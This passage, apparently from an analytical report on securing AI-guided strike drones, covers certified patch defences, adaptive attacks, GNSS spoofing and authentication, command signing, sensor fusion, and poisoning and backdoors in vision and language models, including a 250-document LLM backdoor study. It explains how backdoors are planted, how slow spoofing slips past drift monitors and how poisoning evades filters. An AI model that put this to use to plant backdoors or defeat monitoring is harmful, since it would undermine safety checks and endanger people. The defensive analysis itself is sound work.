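Other certificates cover changes of any strength within a limited area of the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one of the leading methods, PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with blank masks. The designer chooses the masks so that any patch up to a given size falls completely under at least one of them. The software then classifies the image once per mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. If they disagree, one mask may have removed a patch that was fooling the model under the others, so the software keeps each dissenting mask in place and adds a second mask, trying each one in turn. If a dissenting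 answer stays the same whichever mask is added, the software outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs the majority answer from the first round.

The proof assumes that the model labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to that image, some mask covers it, and under that mask the model receives exactly the pixels it would have received from the clean image. Its answer is therefore correct and stays correct under any second mask. A wrong answer under a different first mask is rejected in the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

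Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are labelled correctly and pass this check. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image, placed anywhere in it, and 83.9% accuracy on images without a patch. Tests on such photographs usually use patches covering 1% to 3% of the image, according to *CertMask* (2025).

PatchCleanser's results depend heavily on the task. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one network and 4.8% with another. The networks had not been trained to recognise partly covered signs, so they failed when the defence applied its masks. Training them on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on ordinary images with the defence running fell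 by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. This looks like the most useful result in the area for a weapon's designers, because it suggests that a low certification rate can have a simple remedy. However, it rests on one training run per setting and on 2,000 images.

Certificates for larger patches exist, but they often guarantee less. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among a model's top few guesses, and did so for 29.9% to 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96 pixels. That guarantee may be enough for a photo search, but a drone can't use it to decide whether to fire when "tank" and "bus" are both among the top guesses.

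Overhead detection poses a further problem because the method needs targets that are much bigger in the picture than the patch. A square patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. At the 5.6 centimetres per pixel in Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, that is 1.8 metres, the width of a car. Two masks of that size or larger could hide most of the car, so the model could hardly identify it correctly under every pair of masks.

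Test certificates also start from a clean image, whereas a drone sees a scene that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder problem of certifying images after a patch has been added. Until such methods mature, a certified accuracy of 60% describes a set of test images, and the drone can't use it to determine whether its current image is one of the safe ones.

### Defences that failed once attackers knew about them

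Many other defences were supposed to offer more than hardening or certificates, with fewer drawbacks. Most of those that independent researchers seriously attacked turned out to be weak. A copy of the leaderboard from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, with entries up to November 2020, lists four published defences with robust accuracies of 0%, 0.26%, 0.28% and 1.35%. Two of them had appeared at leading conferences.

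When a defence only appears to work, the usual cause is gradient masking, which makes the gradient, or slope, useless to an attacker without making the model any harder to fool. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. A tiny change usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the calculated slope is zero, and the attack software finds no direction to follow and stops. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the slope and find the same weaknesses as before.

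A model can also look robust by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied models that read marks on ballot papers and found that some had slopes of exactly zero, because they were so confident that the numbers ran into the limits of computer arithmetic. The zero slopes made these models look robust to standard attacks until the researchers changed the attack's loss function.

The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" held up against several strong standard attacks but lost most of its robustness to attacks designed for it. It combines a network's internal signals from several noisy versions of the image at different resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) designed attacks around its randomness and averaging. These cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14%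 on CIFAR-100. The researchers had to correct an earlier version of their report because a bug had let them change the images ten times more than the rules allowed, so claims that a defence is broken need checking as much as claims that it works.

Some defences have held up so far. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image to try to remove the attacker's changes. One lost nearly all its robust accuracy against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design around it. Two others, which fill in realistic detail during reconstruction, lost little. The researchers tried several adaptive attacks before accepting that result, though a better one may still be found. Simpler cleaning did badly against physical changes. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried six standard defences, including JPEG compression, on shadowed traffic signs. None raised accuracy by more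 than 2.3 points, and compression lowered it by 8 points in one case and 12 in another.

Because of these failures, researchers now give little weight to a robustness figure unless the attacker in the test knew the defence and made a serious attempt to get around it. The same standard applies to the separate alarms that some developers run beside a model to flag suspicious images. Such adaptive testing takes a lot of skilled work, so Croce and colleagues use a shortcut for their leaderboard. They accept only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop, because they consider the standard attacks mostly reliable on these. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They do not view defences with provable guarantees with the same suspicion.

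A buyer can also check whether the model's accuracy in a supplier's report rises when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. If it does, something is wrong with the attack, because any change allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed under the larger one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports this pattern in one of its models.

A defence has to withstand an enemy who knows how it works, because one captured drone can reveal its design. Secrecy does make attacks harder, and it may hold on the first day of a war. Defences also tend to work only against particular attacks, according to the GARD programme page, and the enemy can choose a different one.

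### Do vision-language models resist better?

In 2025, MohajerAnsari and colleagues claimed that vision-language models are inherently more robust than conventional networks, even without adversarial training. If this is true, developers could get robustness from broad pre-training without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

The experiment compared six vision-language models with conventional networks on traffic signs, lane keeping and vehicle detection. The researchers first had to fine-tune the vision-language models for driving, since none had identified more than about 31% of traffic signs correctly. They then tested three published attacks: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on cars. The conventional networks lost between 33 and 73 points of accuracy. The best vision-language model, NVILA, lost less than half a point on lanes and vehicles.

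The headline average loss of under 8% is slightly too low, however. Averaging the results in the paper's table gives a loss of 8.7 points for models that each handled one task and 8.3 for models that handled all three. On traffic signs, the single-task models lost 12.7 points on average. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for NVILA's accuracy on shadowed signs, with about 98% in the introduction and 86% in the table. These discrepancies don't change the ranking, and a loss of 13 points is still much better than one of 39 or 73.

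The bigger weakness is that the attackers designed their patterns for conventional networks and didn't adapt them to the vision-language models. Such patterns transfer poorly between unrelated models, so the vision-language models would probably do well here even without any special resistance. To test the claim, someone would have to design shadows, patches and camouflage against these models directly.

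There is some reason to think such attacks would work. Many vision-language models share a public image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers for the language model. The LLaVA models in the experiment use one called CLIP. Li and colleagues list a 2025 attack, AnyAttack, that targets CLIP, and they warn that a compromised encoder affects every model built on it. AnyAttack is a digital attack. It needs full access to the encoder, but anyone can download CLIP. So the 2025 experiment is good evidence that recycled attacks work badly on vision-language models, but little evidence of how those models would fare against an enemy who had prepared for them.

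### What fits on a weapon's computer

Adversarial training requires extra computation only during development, and the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. However, the most robust models tend to be large. On ImageNet, the best hardened model in Croce and colleagues' list is 59.7% accurate under attack, while a small hardened network, ResNet-18, is 25.3% accurate under attack and only 52.9% accurate on ordinary images.

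Better design and training have closed part of that gap. A hardened ConvNeXt-T from 2023 keeps 49.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 35.0% for a hardened ResNet-50 from 2020, which is about the same size. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier teams had used computing power inefficiently. With the same training budget, they beat the previous best approach by one percentage point using a model a third of the size.

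Certificates are harder to fit because they multiply the computation done in flight. The 666 runs per image in the traffic-sign study match the total for 36 single masks and their 630 possible pairs. Suppose a drone's detector takes 10 milliseconds per run and the drone flies at 30 metres a second. An answer takes 0.36 seconds, or 11 metres of flight, if the first 36 runs agree, and 6.7 seconds, or 200 metres, if the software needs all 666. An opponent whose patch can't change the answer may still be able to delay it, because disagreement between the first runs triggers the extra ones. Randomised smoothing with 100,000 copies would take about 17 minutes. A drone could use far fewer copies just to choose a label, but it would get a much smaller guarantee, or none.

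Vision-language models are currently the least suited to onboard hardware. The six that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested took up 6 to 26 gigabytes. One of the LLaVA models needed 851 milliseconds per image on an A100, a data-centre chip, while driving systems typically aim for under 100. NVILA took 80 milliseconds on server hardware, so speed is improving quickly. Compression, the standard way to shrink such models, slowed LLaVA in this test to 2.2 seconds per image with 8-bit weights and 11.7 seconds with 4-bit weights. The researchers consider the models impractical for the computers in today's cars, and a small strike drone has much less room and power than a car.

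## Do authenticated signals and several sensors stop spoofing?

A drone that has the wrong position is dangerous even if its detector never errs. The strike drone in the running example checks its calculated position against a permitted area before it engages. If an opponent shifts that calculated position by a few kilometres, the software may treat a village outside the area as inside it.

An opponent can interfere with the radio signals behind that position by jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out the signals with a stronger transmission, and the receiver usually loses its position fix, which the drone's software can detect at once. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) defines spoofing as the broadcast of false signals with the intent that the victim's receiver will take them for authentic ones.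 A spoofed receiver keeps producing positions that look normal.

### What a secret code adds

A navigation satellite transmits data about its orbit and clock, along with a ranging code, which is a long sequence of +1 and −1 values called chips. The receiver shifts its own copy of the code until it matches the incoming signal. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, from which the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres, and a spoofer who controls the arrival times can control the position the receiver calculates. The codes of open civilian signals are public, so a spoofer can generate them in advance.

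The American M-code and Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS), which serves European governments, derive the ranging code from a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can only guess the code's bits, called chips. *Authentication Security of PRF GNSS Ranging* (Anderson, 2025) analyses a Galileo signal with 5,115 chips per millisecond, or about two million in 400 milliseconds. A guesser would get half of these right on average, with a standard deviation of about 700, so getting even 51% right would be nearly 29 standard deviations better than chance. In a real receiver, noise makes it harder to compare the received chips with the true code. Anderson calculates that 400 milliseconds is still enough, even with a very poor signal, to make a guesser's chance of success about as small as that of guessing a 128-bit key.

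Few weapons can use such a signal yet. The United States launched its first M-code satellite in 2005, and Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026) reports that receivers for ships and aircraft won't finish testing until fiscal 2027. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, has reported on the programme's problems since 2009 and estimates that the forces could need up to a million receivers. The Army has fielded nearly 4,000. The large Gray Eagle is the only Army drone that will get M-code. Small drones don't have enough space or power for a receiver and can't carry the extra weight, and an Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that they will "require other solutions". A miniature receiver for missiles and guided munitions is still in development.

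M-code doesn't defeat jamming either. The RNT Foundation's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026), an advocacy group's comment on the article of the same name, objects to describing the new receivers as jam- and spoof-proof. They resist interference better, but a strong or close enough jammer can still overwhelm them.

### Galileo's open alternative

Since July 2025, anyone with a suitable receiver has been able to authenticate part of Galileo's civilian signal through a service called OSNMA. The satellite attaches a short authentication code to its navigation data, calculated with a key that it hasn't yet published. It broadcasts the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the stored data. A spoofer also learns the key only then, too late to forge the earlier message. The keys form a one-way chain, so a receiver can check each new key against an older one, but nobody can calculate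 the next key from those already published.

The receiver must know roughly what time it is, or an attacker could sign false data with an expired key and pass the data off as current. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* states that the receiver needs a trusted clock accurate to five minutes at startup, and that users don't have to store secret keys. This is an advantage for an expendable drone, because an enemy who recovers the receiver finds no secret navigation keys in it.

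The open service covers less than the government one, however, as the European Union's own comparison shows:

| | OSNMA | Signal Authentication Service (in preparation) | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | Anyone | Authorised governments |
| Authenticates the navigation data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authenticates the ranging code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works in real time | No | No | Yes |

The European Union rates the two public services below governmental standards, and it restricts OSNMA to uses in which a failure can't injure anyone, which rules out weapons. The Signal Authentication Service will let civilian receivers check the ranging code as well. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), internal testing began in December 2025, and nearly all the satellites were due to encrypt the relevant signal by the end of 2026.

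### Genuine signals, replayed

A spoofer can also receive genuine signals and retransmit them, a technique called meaconing. The navigation data is real, so it passes OSNMA authentication. In the simplest case, the victim's receiver calculates the position of the spoofer's receiving antenna instead of its own, and the extra delay appears as an error in the receiver's clock.

In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy of Hexagon, a receiver manufacturer, describe open-air tests of a prototype authenticating receiver at Jammertest, a Norwegian trial, in September 2023. The receiver raised an alert whenever the attackers made up navigation data or authentication bits. In the meaconing test, a powerful jammer first broke the receiver's lock on the real satellites, and the attackers then replayed genuine signals. The receiver reported the data as authentic whenever it had enough to check,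 even though its position was false. On a five-hour drive around Calgary, the receiver could authenticate data more than 99% of the time under open sky but less than 79% of the time among tall buildings downtown.

Encrypting the ranging code makes replay harder but not impossible. Anderson considers an attacker who reads each chip as it arrives and builds a false signal from the results, and concedes that cryptography can't prevent delays. A receiver with its own accurate clock could reject late signals, but a clock error of one microsecond allows an error of about 300 metres in a measured distance. Anderson puts more hope in the attacker needing a large directional antenna, which the authorities could find and destroy. Reading individual chips takes such an antenna because satellite signals are weaker than the background noise. Finding and destroying it seems more realistic near a civilian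 airport than behind an enemy's front line.

### Authenticated commands

An autonomous weapon needs fewer commands than a remotely piloted one, but it may still have to receive a new mission or an order to abort. MAVLink, a protocol that the two leading open-source autopilots use, shows how a drone can check who sent them. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes the procedure. The ground station and the drone share a secret key of 32 bytes, and each message goes through these steps:

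1. The ground station adds a timestamp higher than the one on its previous message.
2. It runs the key, the message and the timestamp through a hash function and attaches the first 48 bits of the result as a signature.
3. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the message if the signatures differ.
4. The drone also discards the message if its timestamp is lower than the last one on that link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock.

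A random guess at the signature succeeds about once in 281 trillion tries. The last step protects against replay by checking the timestamp. A recorded order to return to base will always carry a valid signature, but its timestamp shows that it is old.

In practice, many drones lack this protection. The first version of MAVLink had no authentication, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), and signing is optional in the second. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds that few operators use it. Replay protection also depends on a trustworthy clock. *MAVLink Message Signing*, from the PX4 autopilot project, warns that a drone will usually restart with an old stored timestamp if its operator simply pulls out the battery. MAVLink recommends saving the current time at least once a minute. If the drone takes its time from GPS instead, the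 command link also becomes vulnerable to GPS spoofing. *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol* reports such an attack, which doesn't need the secret key.

A military link also has to survive the capture of a ground station. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a prototype, built for the Portuguese Army's needs, in which every station and vehicle has its own certificate. For each link, the commander signs a credential that lists the permitted commands and an expiry time. After a capture, the commander broadcasts a list of revoked certificates, and every node that receives it drops its connection to the captured node. Each message carries an authentication code, and the receiver ignores duplicates and any message outside a 400-millisecond window.

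The prototype used four computers, one of which stood in for the vehicle. The commander's terminal connected to a ground station in about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and in 16 seconds over tactical radios. A round trip on those radios took 839 to 968 milliseconds, so a one-way trip probably takes longer than the 400-millisecond window. Rebolo and colleagues nevertheless report little message loss, perhaps because the two ends compare clocks at the start of a session and allow for the delay. With delays this long, designers can't make a replay window as short as they'd like. Revocation has a similar weakness, because a jammed drone doesn't receive the new list and may go on accepting a captured station until the station's credential expires.

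The signature also has to travel all the way to the drone. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers sent commands over a 5G network and altered them inside a compromised base station, after it had decrypted the radio traffic. The operator's screen showed an ordinary session while the drone carried out a different command. Encrypting the radio link did not prevent this, but a signature that only the drone checks would have exposed the change. Even a correctly signed command may come from an insider or a captured station. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes this limitation in autopilot software with formal guarantees, produced by a DARPA project. The software rejected every unauthenticated or malformed command but did not protect against valid commands with harmful effects.

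### Checking one position against another

Since replayed signals can pass a cryptographic check, the drone needs evidence from outside the satellite system. An inertial navigator estimates how far the drone has moved by adding up measurements of its acceleration and rotation. It receives no radio signals, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio.

Suppose the difference between the satellite fix and the inertial estimate normally has a random error of $\sigma = 10$ metres along each of two axes. The software squares the two differences, adds them and divides by the normal variance:

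$$D = \frac{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that $D$ exceeds a value $t$ without an attack is $e^{-t/2}$. For $t = 9.21$ that chance is 1%, so a threshold of 9.21 accepts 99% of genuine fixes. A sudden jump of 40 metres gives $D = 1600/100 = 16$, and the software flags it. A discrepancy of 5 metres gives $D = 25/100 = 0.25$, which the software does not flag because about 88% of genuine fixes differ by at least that much.

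With one check a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 100 seconds. To cut this to one in a million checks, the designer must raise the threshold to 27.6. An attacker can then shift the position by 52 metres in one step without setting off the alarm, compared with 30 metres at the 1% rate.

This is why monitors also accumulate evidence over many checks. Random errors tend to cancel, but a steady push in one direction doesn't. If the average discrepancy over $N$ independent checks is still 5 metres, the corresponding score is $0.25N$, which passes the 9.21 threshold at the 37th check. If the drone flies at 30 metres a second and the monitor checks once a second, the drone has flown 1.1 kilometres by then. Real errors persist from one second to the next, so the checks aren't fully independent and a real monitor needs longer.

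A patient attacker can exploit the inertial navigator's drift. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Designers normally correct this drift with satellite fixes. But if the attacker shifts the false satellite position slowly enough, the corrections pull the inertial estimate along with it, and the two continue to agree.

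A drone can break this loop by matching its camera view to a stored map, which gives a position that doesn't drift or depend on radio. Comparing satellite, inertial and image positions may also let the software work out which source is wrong, whereas two sources would only show that one of them is. DARPA's RACER programme has had vehicles drive off-road without satellite navigation. But a camera finds few features to match over water or in thick fog, and the fighting may have changed the ground since the map was made.

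*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) warns that inertial and camera checks may be impractical where cost, weight or power is tightly limited, and favours checks within the receiver. Genuine signals arrive at a predictable low power from satellites all over the sky, while a lone spoofer's signals all come from one direction and may be too strong or distort the receiver's code matching. Distortion monitoring alone can fail against a much stronger false signal, because the receiver can no longer detect the genuine one. The paper therefore proposes monitoring power and distortion together, so that an attacker who evades one check is more likely to trigger the other.

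### Several sensors, one decision

Sensor fusion applies the same idea to targets by combining what several sensors detect. A painted board that looks like a tank on camera has no warm engine and does not reflect radar as a tank would.

How much this helps depends on how the software combines the sensors' results. Suppose the drone has three sensors, a decoy fools each one 20% of the time, independently of the others, and each sensor misses a hidden tank 20% of the time.

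| The drone reports a tank if | Decoys reported as tanks | Hidden tanks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three detect it | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three detect it | 0.8% | 48.8% |

No rule for combining sensors is best against both decoys and hiding. If all three sensors must agree that a target is present, decoys rarely work, but an enemy who wants to hide a tank needs to fool only one sensor. Requiring agreement may still be the right choice for a weapon, because missing a tank is usually less harmful than striking a bus.

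The 0.8% in the table holds only if the sensors are fooled independently. Suppose 5% of decoys fool all three sensors at once, for example because they have a metal skin and a heater, and each sensor's overall rate remains 20%. Then 5.4% of decoys pass the strictest rule, nearly seven times as many. A shared model can also make the sensors fail together. If one network processes all the sensor data and an attacker finds a weakness in its last layers, the number of sensors matters much less.

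One sensor can also outweigh the others. Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* describes weapons that merge optical, infrared, acoustic and radar data into one probability score and lock on when the score passes a threshold. Training might give the optical camera 80% of the weight, because it was the most informative sensor in clean data, and the thermal camera and radar 10% each. A dummy tank that scores 0.9 on the optical camera and zero on the others would then get 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would report a tank even though two of its three sensors had detected nothing. A developer can test for this by making one sensor at a time contradict the others.

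Experiments have not settled how well fusion resists a determined opponent. Li and colleagues list the fragility of multimodal fusion among the problems that researchers have overlooked. There are good figures for the narrower task of telling a genuine drone from an impostor. In *Securing UAV Communications by Fusing Cross-Layer Fingerprints*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) identified drones by combining small quirks in their radio transmissions and motion sensors. Their system was 98.6% accurate when it knew all the drones, and 97.5% accurate when two unknown drones impersonated genuine ones. It outperformed existing methods, which typically use only one kind of fingerprint. But an error rate of one in 40 is far too high for the system to replace a cryptographic signature, and the result doesn't show that fusion would recognise a fake tank.

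### Lost links in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made interference with drones routine, but reliable figures are scarce, and the two cited here come from combatants with a reason to boast. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives a two-month figure from the Ukrainian side, relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. EW stands for electronic warfare, and "lost" does not specify what happened to the drones. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* quotes a Russian commander who claims that only 10 of 100 Ukrainian drones reach their targets. The headline attributes all the other losses to electronic warfare, but the commander also mentions high ground, which blocks radio links even without jamming.

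Observers in Ukraine describe more jamming than spoofing. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* reports that Russian forces are much better at broadband noise jamming than at systematic spoofing, and that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones. The video link is more vulnerable, since the pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by the picture. Spoofing is nevertheless common in the wider region. The European Commission (2025) reports that satellite navigation users experience daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

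An army can also lose a link because its supplier switches off the service, which signatures and anti-jam antennas cannot prevent. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range.

Both sides have looked for ways to operate drones without a radio link. Ukraine guides some drones through fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes greater reliance on AI as a vital alternative when jamming cuts the operator off. Wilson and Donnelly describe kits that Ukraine has fitted to tens of thousands of drones, including 33,000 kits from the company Auterion. The pilot flies towards the target and draws a box around it on the screen, and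 the software steers the rest of the way without GPS or a video link. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

Manufacturers may overstate how independently their weapons operate. Kalashnikov advertises AI target recognition for its KUB munition, but Wilson and Donnelly find that it seems to work more like a GPS-guided weapon with simple contrast tracking. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, cheap weapons will probably go without much shielding or hardening against interference, because these add cost and weight and shorten flights.

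Jamming the control link doesn't stop a drone that finishes its attack by camera, so its opponents have to deal with the camera instead, and they may not need adversarial patches to do it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, conditions in which Russian drones have the most trouble seeing them.

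## Can poisoned training data and hidden backdoors be found?

Poisoning, the corruption of training data, builds a fault into the weights of the drone's model, whereas adversarial patches and spoofed signals leave the model unchanged.

General poisoning lowers accuracy. If someone swaps "tank" and "bus" on a fifth of the labels, the detector gets worse at telling the two apart, and a test on a few hundred correctly labelled pictures will probably show it. The test pictures have to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. They also have to cover the right conditions, since an intruder may damage the model only for one kind of terrain, as in the earlier DARPA example.

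A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and ordinary testing misses it. To see why, take the linear classifier from earlier and add one input, $x_T$, which is 1 if a particular marking is in the picture and 0 if it isn't:

$$f_w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + w_T x_T$$

Suppose every truck with the marking in the training set is labeled "no vehicle", so training sets $w_T$ to −2. A truck that scores 0.6 without the marking then scores −1.4 with it. In pictures without the marking, the software multiplies $w_T$ by zero, so testing the software on a million of them would give no information about $w_T$.

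An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses a pattern and the model learns to respond to it, whereas the designer of an adversarial patch has to search for a pattern that works. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors whose trigger is a natural feature, such as a red car, so the attacker changes only the labels, not the images. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, ran to find backdoors in finished models. TrojAI's test team built object detectors in which a trigger deleted a detection, added a false one, moved one or changed its label. In one example, the detector finds every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it.

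### Four sources of outside data

Large open image collections are often lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a site's owner lets its domain name lapse, whoever buys the name controls the pictures behind the links. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, estimates that buying enough lapsed domains to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and in some cases $60.

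Buyers of commercial imagery know who sold it, but they usually can't observe who labelled the pictures or what instructions the labellers had. An opponent who knows when a commercial satellite will pass over can also arrange what it photographs.

BadNets, the first published backdoor attack on image classifiers, showed that a backdoor in a pretrained model can survive when a developer adapts the model with new data. A later attack, BadEncoder, put a backdoor into an image encoder, and it carried over to several tasks. Reese and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. When researchers ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Other investigators have found models in these repositories that contained ordinary malicious code.

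Retraining on battlefield recordings lets the enemy choose part of the training set. The risk is greatest when a hurried developer lets the current detector label the new footage. If the enemy disguises a tank so that the detector labels it "bus", the next version will learn that the disguised tank is a bus. The NSA wants developers to repeat verification and validation every time new data enters a model, but an army at war may not want to wait for that.

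### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker who controls only a few items in a huge dataset can plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger and writing normally otherwise.

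Inserting 100 poisoned documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The linear example suggests why the number of poisoned pictures can matter more than their share of the training data. Only marked pictures change $w_T$ during training, because all others multiply it by zero. If each marked picture changes it by −0.01, 200 of them bring it to −2, whether there are ten thousand clean pictures or ten million. But deep networks reuse the same weights for many purposes, so clean data can weaken a backdoor. This happened slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned 6.9-billion-weight model on clean text alone.

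The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to image detectors. The study tested only language models, and its poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), including hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Each document gave the model hundreds of chances to learn the wrong behaviour, whereas a poisoned picture supplies one wrong label or a few wrong boxes. A trigger phrase also reaches a language model in exactly the same form each time, while a marking on a vehicle looks different depending on distance, angle and light. Sets of military vehicle pictures are also much smaller than the text of the web. In a set of 10,000 pictures, 250 poisoned ones would be 2.5%, which a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing.

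NSA guidance published five months before the study suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. Given the study's findings, such dilution looks like weak protection, at least for language models.

### Tracking and signing the data

NSA (2025) released the joint guidance on 22 May. It is addressed to defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others, and it recommends rather than orders. Its ten practices begin with provenance, the verifiable record of where data came from and what people did to it. The main tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Put together, the advice on hashes and signatures works like this:

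1. The supplier computes a hash of every picture and signs the original dataset.
2. The developer recomputes the hashes on download and discards anything that doesn't match.
3. Each later change, such as a cropped picture, becomes a new entry in a database that allows additions but normally no edits, and the person who made the change signs it.
4. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

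A signed record of each picture's hash and source would defeat the attack through lapsed domain names, provided that the supplier computed the hashes while the pictures were still good. The signature proves that nobody has altered the data since it was signed, but not that the labels were right to begin with. An insider can sign a false label with a valid key, and a drone's camera will produce a properly signed recording of a scene that the enemy staged. A developer who later discovers one poisoned picture can still use the record to find everything else from the same source, remove it and retrain.

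The other practices are trusted computing infrastructure, access controls, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessment. Several of these mainly keep data secret, which does little to stop a supplier from poisoning it before delivery. The guidance also tells buyers to seek certification that a dataset or pretrained model contains no *known* compromised data, but a careless supplier can honestly certify this without checking. Its best advice is probably that an organisation that lacks the resources to check a web-crawled dataset shouldn't use one for now.

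The guidance treats a slow decline as a sign of data drift (also called distribution shift) and an abrupt change as a sign of a poisoning attack. That rule won't catch a backdoor, which has no measurable effect until its trigger appears, and a patient opponent can poison the data slowly enough to look like drift.

### Filtering out odd examples

NSA also recommends anomaly detection before training, which means looking for examples that differ statistically from the rest. Suppose 250 of 100,000 pictures are poisoned, and a filter flags 80% of the poisoned ones and 1% of the clean ones. Reviewers then have about 1,200 pictures to check, including 200 poisoned ones, while the other 50 poisoned pictures stay in the training set. Whether 50 are enough for a backdoor depends on the model and the trigger.

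The 80% figure is optimistic against a careful attacker. Reese and colleagues describe Poison Frogs, a "clean-label" attack in which every picture looks normal and has a correct label. Filtering can also remove useful pictures, because the oddest ones in an unpoisoned dataset include the rare examples that a weapon's detector most needs, such as a tank in snow or one half hidden by a wall. If reviewers are short of time and delete everything the filter flags, they make the detector worse in those conditions.

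### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who receives a finished model may have no access to its training data. One option is to search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, takes each possible label $t$ in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{i} L\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\; t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

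The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, $p$ is the patch's pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term penalises large patches. If a patch must cover 15% of the picture to make the model output most labels, but only 1% to make it output "bus", someone may have trained a backdoor for "bus" into the model.

Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. It takes a lot of computation and works best on compact patches, the kind of trigger it is designed to find. The test team therefore also built triggers that tint the whole image like a photo filter, and others that work only on one class of object or in one part of the image.

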